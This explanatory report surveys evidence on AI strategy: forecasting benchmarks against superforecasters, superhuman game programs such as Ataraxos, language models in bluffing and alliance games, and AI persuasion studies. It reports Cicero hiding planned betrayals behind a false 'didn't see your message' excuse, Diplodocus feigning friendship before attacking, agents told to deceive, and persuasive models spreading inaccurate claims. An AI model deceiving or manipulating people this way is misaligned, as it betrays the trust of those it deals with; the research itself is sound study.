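| Forecaster | Event 1 (happens) | Event 2 (doesn't) | Event 3 (doesn't) | Brier score | Brier Index |
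|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 30% | 10% | 0.047 | 78 |
| Bold | 99% | 5% | 90% | 0.271 | 48 |
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 50 |

The bold forecaster was closer than the careful one on two of the three events, but did worse overall than someone who said 50% every time, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident mistake. The Brier Index in the last column, 100 × (1 − √B), converts the score to a scale where 100 is perfect.

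The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, uses this index to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each round has 500 questions about future events, so no model can have read the answers in training. Half are *dataset questions*, generated by a program from public records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The rest are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill, because language models are especially good at looking up data and working out how often something has happened before.

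The humans and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on questions where the markets averaged 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. A negative score means they beat the market.

### The July 2026 result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the start-up Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model check the reasoning.

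"Indistinguishable" means that the institute tested for a difference in accuracy and could not establish one. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead.

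On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6. Their score fell even though their forecasts had not changed, because newer questions were harder for the markets to predict and this shifted the index. The best AI score therefore improved by more than these figures suggest.

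### Objections to the comparison

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes that AI has matched the best human forecasters. The human scores come from a single occasion in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions largely alone and with little chance to revise. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and experiments have found that teams outperform individuals. The company also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are very different from the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring.

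The design also helps the humans by comparing one AI with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member's, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out. That matters less for a system like Cassi's, which combines several models. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to have come out by early December.

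Luck is another concern. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent warns that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". To test how serious this problem is, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters with the market prices on the same questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did reliably better. On a simpler test without that correction, 90 were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were only as good as the market, about two would look better than it by chance, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

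Dominus thinks Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without it, both beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, because ForecastBench included them from the start as the human standard. It is weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had ranked first on much of the same data.

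Another problem is that the forecasters could see market prices. Anyone who submitted the price shown in the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the index. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still less than copying it would have scored. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than copying, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 more. Both therefore seem to add something to the price, but much of their scores may come from the price itself. The main test by Dominus is also harsher than it sounds, because it uses prices from the day forecasts were due, which were ten days newer than those in the prompts and more accurate.

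Other evidence on whether AI adds anything to market prices is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price. But averaging its forecasts with the price beat the price alone, so the forecasts must have contained information that the price didn't. The Financial Times tested another AI on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, that AI only equalled the market and relied heavily on market trackers, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so one or two surprises could change that record.

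### Contests on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, against the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each one and could discuss it with one another, while the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

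100 · ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below shows what each average would mean if every question had a yes-or-no answer.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' typical probability for what happened, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
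| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros' lead in both 2026 seasons was far too small to rule out chance. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. That interval is better evidence of parity than the ForecastBench result because it limits how large the true difference could be. The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone two years ago doesn't apply here either, since the Pros worked together on the same questions as the bots.

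The best individual humans still have a small lead. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten individual places. Wilson reports that in summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots does not close the gap. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, much worse than the ten best bots.

The Metaculus Cup is a looser competition in which humans and bots enter as individuals. Humans came first and second in the spring 2026 cup, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In the summer cup, a bot was leading on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten places, though those standings were not final, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The fall cup runs until 1 January 2027 and has no winner yet (Metaculus, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

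Trading profits look more dramatic but are weaker evidence of accuracy. Besides the founder who turned $35 into $2 million, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a company that beat the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. A bot also beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. And a trader on a prediction market only has to beat the people on the other side of the bet, many of whom are casual gamblers and much easier to beat than superforecasters.

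### Did forecasting arrive with general ability?

Most of the improvement seems to have come from better general models. In spring, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions but different models or research methods. In all eight pairs that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the version that reasoned more did better. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind systems that start-ups have built for forecasting. Specialised software also helps. The best of Metaculus's simple bots fell from second place in mid-2025 to 18th in spring 2026 as other entrants improved the programs around their models.

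De Neufville had expected judgement to hold AI back, because models lack people's lived experience of how things usually go. He now thinks judgement matters less, since human forecasters often use it in place of research they have no time to do. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's bot, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one cup question.

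This is some evidence that forecasting, one part of strategy, comes with general intelligence. But forecasting was the part most likely to do so, because its results arrive quickly and are easy to score. The parts of strategy that lack such feedback could still lag well behind.

### A plateau or a climb

AI's progress after it matches the best human forecasters will be more informative than the match itself. If AI keeps improving at other tasks but its forecasts stay at that level, that will support the claim that most of the remaining forecasting error is irreducible. Superhuman strategy would then have to come from something other than better foresight, such as persuasion, planning, or the speed and low cost of AI decisions. If AI forecasters become much more accurate than the best humans, that will show that experts were not close to the limit in a field where sceptics had specifically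 predicted they were. It would also weaken the case for similar limits in negotiation or military planning. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted in July that the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive after two.

The two outcomes may be harder to tell apart than that, because Metaculus measures bots against people, and de Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI for research. If better models help both sides equally, both will become more accurate while the gap stays near zero. The 2024 human baseline is fixed, so it may still be useful for detecting whether AI forecasts are becoming more accurate, even though it is a poor guide to how good superforecasters are now.

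The contests are also small. With 99 questions, the spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is therefore not evidence that scores have levelled off or that they are rising. A large lead would be easier to detect. If the Pros gave an event a 50% chance and an AI gave it 54%, the AI would gain 7.7 points if the event happened. If most questions left that much room for improvement, one season would be enough to detect the lead, but many questions leave less. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions already have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

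### What forecasting skill leaves out

A strategist has to choose between actions, but forecasting scores hardly reward being able to tell which action is better. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of winning a contract if it cuts its price and a 55% chance if it offers faster delivery. A forecaster who says 57.5% in both cases has an expected Brier score only 0.0006 worse than one who gives the true probabilities, but can't help the company choose between the two options.

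Choosing well requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and experts there still think AI is behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because if voters tend to elect the opposition when the economy is already weak, an opposition victory will be associated with a weak economy without causing it. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay from there many times. Performance in the game is only indirect evidence about causal forecasts in the real world.

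Typical tournament questions also don't test whether AI can anticipate an opponent's reactions. They ask about things like car deliveries or petrol prices, which don't change because a bot made a forecast. But if a general predicts an attack at the northern bridge and moves troops there, the enemy may see them and attack in the south instead. The forecast would then score badly, though it may have been correct when the general made it and may have saved the bridge. A good strategist would also have predicted the enemy's response to the troops. Alur and colleagues note a similar effect in financial markets, where widespread use of AI forecasters may make later predictions harder.

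Finally, the scores cover short periods. The spring questions on Metaculus all resolved within about five months. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had counted towards their score by August 2026. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that practice on short questions may even teach the wrong habits for long ones. For example, expecting slow change works well for the next three months but can mislead forecasters about the next 20 years. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on nothing changing.

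The record on AI progress suggests that the danger is real. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Questions that take longer to resolve often have no record to check. When Alexander asked about the chance of halving the rate of colds and similar infections by 2040, the forecasts from two AI systems were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. These forecasts agree closely, but their accuracy can't be checked until 2040.

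## Can an AI be superhuman at strategy in one domain without being general?

In games, an AI can be superhuman at strategy without being general. Programs that can do nothing else already beat the best people at games that involve bluffing, scouting and planning. It is less clear how much real-world strategy is similar enough to those games for the same methods to work. If a lot of it is, AI could become superhuman at parts of strategy well before anyone builds AGI.

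### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play the board wargame Stratego better than the best humans. Each of the two players secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. More than 10^33 arrangements are possible, whereas an opponent in Texas hold'em can hold only one of 1,326 hands. The methods that beat poker professionals need more computation as hidden information grows, so they could not handle Stratego. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, as Zewe reported in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

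Ataraxos learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with no knowledge of good play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and training makes choices that led to a win more likely. When information is hidden, a program trained this way can keep cycling between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose copy favours rock will switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It may never settle on playing each a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. The researchers prevented this by pulling the program's choices towards random play. They began with a strong pull and large changes to the networks, then reduced both together. Reducing the pull too quickly gave fast early gains but often left the program easy to exploit.

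The researchers then trained a belief network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play records include the true identity of every piece, so training could correct each guess.

During a real game, Ataraxos searches before every move. It draws plausible arrangements from the belief network, tries each candidate move against them, and lets the move network play both sides for a while. It then estimates how good the resulting positions are. In its main match it looked 40 moves ahead in 1,000 such trials and took about 1.3 seconds per move. It does not simply play the move with the best estimate. It chooses the probabilities π that maximise

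Σ π(a)·q(a) − α·D(π, ρ) − (1/η)·D(π, π₀)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of move a, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term keeps π close to near-random play, ρ, and the third keeps it close to the move network's first proposal, π₀. Suppose two moves are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and both ρ and π₀ give them equal probability. With α at 0.1 and η at 10 (made-up values), Ataraxos would play the better move 73% of the time, so an opponent who had worked out the same move values still couldn't be sure which move it would play.

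The researchers tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. In 20 games over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Between equal players, such a lopsided result in the 16 decisive games would occur about once in 3,900 matches. That figure treats the games as independent, but Niemeijer had the advantage of being able to study the program between games, while it could not adapt to him. Visitors to the 2025 world championship later played Ataraxos 40 times and won twice.

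Training cost a few thousand dollars. It took 16 graphics processors a week, plus four processors running for four days to train the belief network. An earlier industrial effort used computing that cost about 500 times as much and did not reach the level of the top humans.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build programs for three other games. One beat three world champions at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego. The others set new records for AI at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The method is therefore fairly general, but each program plays only the game it was trained on.

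Other researchers have had similar results. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that was trained in seven days on four processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play at Fog of War chess, in which much of the board is hidden. The learning methods don't have to be specialised either. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) found that three families of specialised game-theory methods did no better than generic reinforcement learning across more than 7,000 training runs. Several of the Ataraxos researchers also worked on that study.

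### Why these games are learnable

All these games have fixed rules and a clear winner. A computer can play them millions of times using very little compute, and it can go back to any position and try a different move.

These features largely remove the problem of distant rewards that Barak and Edelman raised. Ataraxos's training games averaged roughly 1,300 moves, but when a program plays a copy of itself, one of the two wins unless the game is drawn. Even a beginner therefore wins often, and its opponent improves along with it. The move network also learns to predict the winner from any position, so training can credit a good move long before the game ends. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, which would take a person about 9,300 years of nonstop play at half an hour per game.

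Stratego also has only two players, and their interests are directly opposed. Games like that have a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, however they play. Ataraxos could approach such a strategy without learning anything about people.

The guarantee no longer holds when a third player joins. Suppose three people must divide £300 by majority vote. Any two of them can share the money and leave the third with nothing, whatever the third does. Success then depends on whether others want you as an ally, and copies of a program may choose allies very differently than people do. Programs trained together at a cooperative game can also develop signals that a human partner would not understand.

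### Diplomacy and the need for allies

Diplomacy, a board game about European powers before the First World War, is one such game. Players negotiate, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they need one another's help to do well. In 2022 Meta introduced two AI systems, Cicero for the full game and Diplodocus for a version that forbids talking. Both relied heavily on data about how humans play.

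Cicero combined a planner, which chose moves, with a language model, which wrote candidate messages consistent with those moves. A filter then rejected any message that would damage Cicero's position. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, calls both systems superhuman. That seems too strong for Cicero, since ranking in the top 10% is well short of beating the best players. *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on poker-playing language models, calls Cicero's play human-level.

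Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that it generally did not lie about its plans, because players trust liars less afterwards. When it was about to betray someone, every honest message would have hurt its position, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. If it still needed the player afterwards, it would often open the next round with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, he said, as long as Cicero did not use it on the same person repeatedly.

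Diplodocus had to negotiate through its moves. In one game it entered Zijlstra's territory, which usually means war, and then repeatedly ordered support for his units when this had no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked. In another game, playing as England, it abandoned its whole homeland, later recaptured part of it and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra has copied some of its ideas. He thinks its boldest opening would probably improve his average result, but he hasn't adopted it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

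His reluctance makes sense outside tournaments. Suppose a strategy brings triumph 70% of the time and ruin the other 30%. It might come top over 1,000 games, but a government that used it three times in a row would have only a 34% chance of avoiding ruin. Training a system to maximise its average score gives it no incentive to avoid that risk unless its trainers make the score account for ruin.

### Which real domains resemble games?

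Zewe suggests that Ataraxos could be adapted to help people with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues say this requires a problem that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Real domains vary widely in how well they can be simulated.

| Domain | Fixed rules? | Clear winner? | Cheap repetition? | Chance to start again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
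| Trading | Mostly, though rivals adapt | Yes, profit | Yes | Only on past prices |
| Cyber operations | Mostly, set by the software | Usually | Yes, on copied networks | Yes, on copied networks |
| Military planning | For machines and terrain | Often disputed | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |
| Election campaigns | Yes | Yes | Only for single messages | No |
| Running a country | No | No | No | No |

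Trading gives a clear score within seconds or days, and a system can replay past prices any number of times. But the records don't show how other traders would have reacted to the system's own orders, which hardly matters for an order worth £10,000 but matters a great deal for one worth £1 billion.

Cyber operations may be the domain best suited to a narrow AI that is superhuman at strategy. Researchers can copy a company's network, have one program attack it while another defends it, and then reset it. Because the two sides' interests are nearly opposite, the programs should learn a lot from self-play. But the copy leaves out the employees, who might open a false invoice or notice something odd.

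Only some parts of military planning suit these methods. Aircraft, missiles and supply routes obey known physics, so a simulator can represent them well. But no simulator can reliably predict whether a bombed government will surrender or whether its neighbour will join the war. An AI could therefore become superhuman at planning an air defence while remaining a poor judge of whether to fight.

Election strategy is hard to learn because an election gives only one result every few years, even though most democracies have fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Some campaign work is much easier to learn. For example, a campaign can show 50 versions of an advertisement to thousands of voters and compare the responses within a week. A narrow system might soon surpass any consultant at choosing advertisements and still be poor at deciding what the candidate should stand for.

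Running a country fails every test in the table. Governments can change the rules, people disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can rerun a decade with a different tax policy.

Narrow strategic superiority could therefore plausibly come first in trading, cyber operations and the more mechanical parts of war. It would matter even if it stayed within those domains, because money and access to computers are useful for almost any other aim. But a trading program can't use its profits to build an alliance, so a person or a more general system would have to do that.

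### Language models in games of alliance and bluff

General language models are roughly the opposite. They can talk to anyone and contain a great deal of information about people, but they played surprisingly badly in several 2026 studies.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player conquest game in which players make private deals that nobody has to keep. In 82 games, each with one person and three AI opponents, the people won 41.5%. From the same starting positions, an average agent from a pool of six models won 22.0%, slightly less than the 25% expected if all players were equally skilled. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, won 44.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the human result. But the human players were university students and staff, so this shows parity with amateurs.

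The average agent negotiated generously, promising to send troops to the other side about six times as often per deal as people did. When O'Neill and colleagues told the agents to bargain harder, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Because instructions can improve results this much, part of the weakness probably comes from the helpful manner that developers train into models, which is easier to change than a lack of ability.

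Other failures look more like poor play. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), seven cheaper models played a card game of auctions and bluffing that lasts 50 to 60 turns. A simple program that counted cards and estimated its opponents' money outranked six of the seven, although the models received the same information. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly outperformed this program and the two other simple programs in the study. Models overbid, raised their own bids and started trades when they had no money. Müller and Müller ran the models at a low reasoning setting, which may have held them back.

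In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for where such failures begin by tracing how a model goes from observations to beliefs to actions. They fitted simple formulas, called probes, to the internal activity of three open models to read out each model's beliefs about its opponent. In four of five tasks, these internal beliefs were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

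The beliefs became less reliable as games went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type plays it 40% of the time. The correct rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.4)

so each A should double the odds that the opponent is of the first type. Early in a game, Llama 3.1 changed its internal beliefs by about the right amount. Later it changed them too little. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at first and changing course once the model had stopped paying enough attention.

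The models also failed to act on what they had worked out. In about 95% of the repeated two-player games, the best reply to a model's own internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its internal beliefs would have gained it almost all of the rest. For these games, the main problem was turning a decent estimate into a decision, which outside software could fix much more easily than ignorance of the opponent. But the prompt told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and the main tests covered only models small enough to inspect.

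Poker studies describe the same gap between knowing and doing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found this gap even in the larger models it tested. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports that models can often discuss odds and bluffing fluently yet misjudge how often to bluff. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which uses the specialist program GTO Wizard as its standard, found that models from early 2026 varied their play too little and were probably easy to exploit.

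These results may already be out of date for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors in the generated betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, but it too varied its play less than it should have. None of the studies tested a model of that generation in a long game involving alliances.

### Does narrow skill transfer?

Skill learned through self-play often stays in its own domain. *Stratagem* (2026) explains that a reward for winning reinforces whatever led to the win, which may be a fact about one game, such as "King beats Queen". A habit that would also help elsewhere, such as listing the possibilities and working out the expected value of each, gets no extra reward. Ataraxos is an extreme case, since everything it has learned concerns pieces on a particular board.

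Language models may transfer more of what they learn to other domains, because they start with general knowledge and reason in words. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained them by self-play on several simple games and then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. Scores rose by up to 10.5%, although the training included no material from those subjects. Models trained by self-play also outscored models trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model on all eight benchmarks. This is good evidence that games can teach general reasoning, but it doesn't show that training on card games would help a model in contests with real people, such as a hostile takeover.

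General models may not need narrow skill of their own if they can draw on outside tools or expertise. *PokerSkill* describes ToolPoker, a system in which a language model queries a poker solver for moves. *PokerSkill* itself gives models detailed expert rules in writing, and they play competitively with no extra training and no solver. Models can also be trained on a solver's answers, which in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* halved the distance between their play and the solver's. Cicero was an early example of combining a planner with a language model, each doing what the other could not.

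Borrowing a solver's skill works well in poker because the model can state the position exactly and the solver's answer is a legal move. A merger has no standard description, so the model would have to decide who the players are, what each wants and which actions are possible before any specialist program could help. If the model left out a regulator, the program would solve the wrong problem, however good its answer. Framing the problem is itself strategic work, and it is probably the harder part in most real contests.

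A general agent could also build its own specialized systems. The computing for Ataraxos cost less than many companies spend on a day of legal advice, and its design is public. For a domain with fixed rules, most of the remaining work is programming a fast simulator. AI has improved very quickly at programming, so one general system might acquire many narrow strategic skills in a short time. For coalition politics, the agent would also need accurate knowledge of how particular people respond to offers and threats, which better programming alone would not provide.

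## Could superhuman persuasion come before general intelligence?

Persuasion may be the first social skill at which AI surpasses the best humans. In a post on 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI head Sam Altman said he expected AI to surpass people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and that some very strange outcomes might follow. Altman gave no reason, but a plausible one is that language models work in words and a developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation has changed someone's mind.

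*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already suggested that such a skill might shift power through chatbots that promote an ideology, news feeds that select what people read, and "coaches" that tell a person what to say next in an argument. These tools would need neither general intelligence nor goals of their own. They could learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists had only slow, unreliable evidence of what worked. Political and religious movements would use these tools to win converts and keep members loyal. The biggest movements would have the most data and money, so the world might end up with fewer, more rigid ideologies. Societies would then be worse at solving shared problems, including the risks from AI, and people could lose influence over the future without any AI trying to take it.

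Kokotajlo called this speculation, expected gradual progress and thought that defences would improve too. The argument works without mind control, since a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would already matter. But AI would have to change what large numbers of people believe or do in ordinary life, and there is much less evidence that it can do this than that it can win a short debate.

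### Contests against human persuaders

The first contests set AI against ordinary people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and in half the debates it knew the person's age, gender, education, politics and a few other details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between humans (95% interval 26% to 161%). Setting ties aside, that makes GPT-4 the more persuasive debater in

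1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

of comparisons. Without the details, it was not reliably better than a human. The result seemed to show that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim. A calculation error had made the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 look statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the correct figure was 0.07.

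*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people who were paid to persuade. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions, while a human or AI partner argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human partners earned a bonus whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and the paid humans 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less willing to follow it afterwards, but they did not lose trust in human partners in the same way. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did no better than the humans overall, though it was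 better at misleading people.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes mixed results, with AI matching or beating human persuaders in some studies and doing worse in others, and attributes much of the variation to context.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be human or AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

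| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. So in this setting, AI persuasion is superhuman by the standard of the best individuals. The experiment did not include human teams, and the platform did not allow pasting. In a real campaign, one person can research, another can write and a third can paste in prepared answers.

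### More claims, not deeper insight

AI's lead came mostly from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions.

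Matching coached champions at their own pace is still expert-level persuasion, but it isn't evidence that AI understands people better than the champions do. AI's lead might also shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words instantly.

An earlier and larger experiment had pointed to the same cause. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

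This strategy made the models less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims accurate when it used the information strategy, compared with 78% when it used others. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People in the later contest with debaters also mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so an AI trying to persuade them has little reason to be accurate.

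The 2025 experiment also gives some support to the idea that persuasion could come early. The researchers estimated that ten times more training computation would add only 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. Specialised training can move persuasion ahead of a model's other abilities, but so far the most persuasive systems have all depended on strong general models.

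### From changed opinions to costly actions

A shift on an opinion scale doesn't commit a person to anything, so it's weak evidence about what they would do. Two research groups have tested AI persuasion on real choices. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions under their own names and email addresses. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". In the final round of the contest with debaters, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

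| What people did | With AI persuasion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition | 13 to 20 percentage points more often than after a neutral chat | No human persuaders tested |
| Gave to charity | 21p more than after a neutral chat | 7p more with professional canvassers |
| Chose a sponsored book | 61% | 22% with an ordinary search page |
| Chose the wrong quiz answer and lost money | 45% | 38% with a paid human persuader, 30% alone |

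AI can therefore influence actions as well as opinions, but an AI that is better at one is not reliably better at the other. In the petition experiments, how much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it gained (0.05 and 0.18). Of the eight strategies, the information strategy was the best at changing opinions and the worst at gaining signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so the AI was mobilising existing supporters more than creating new ones.

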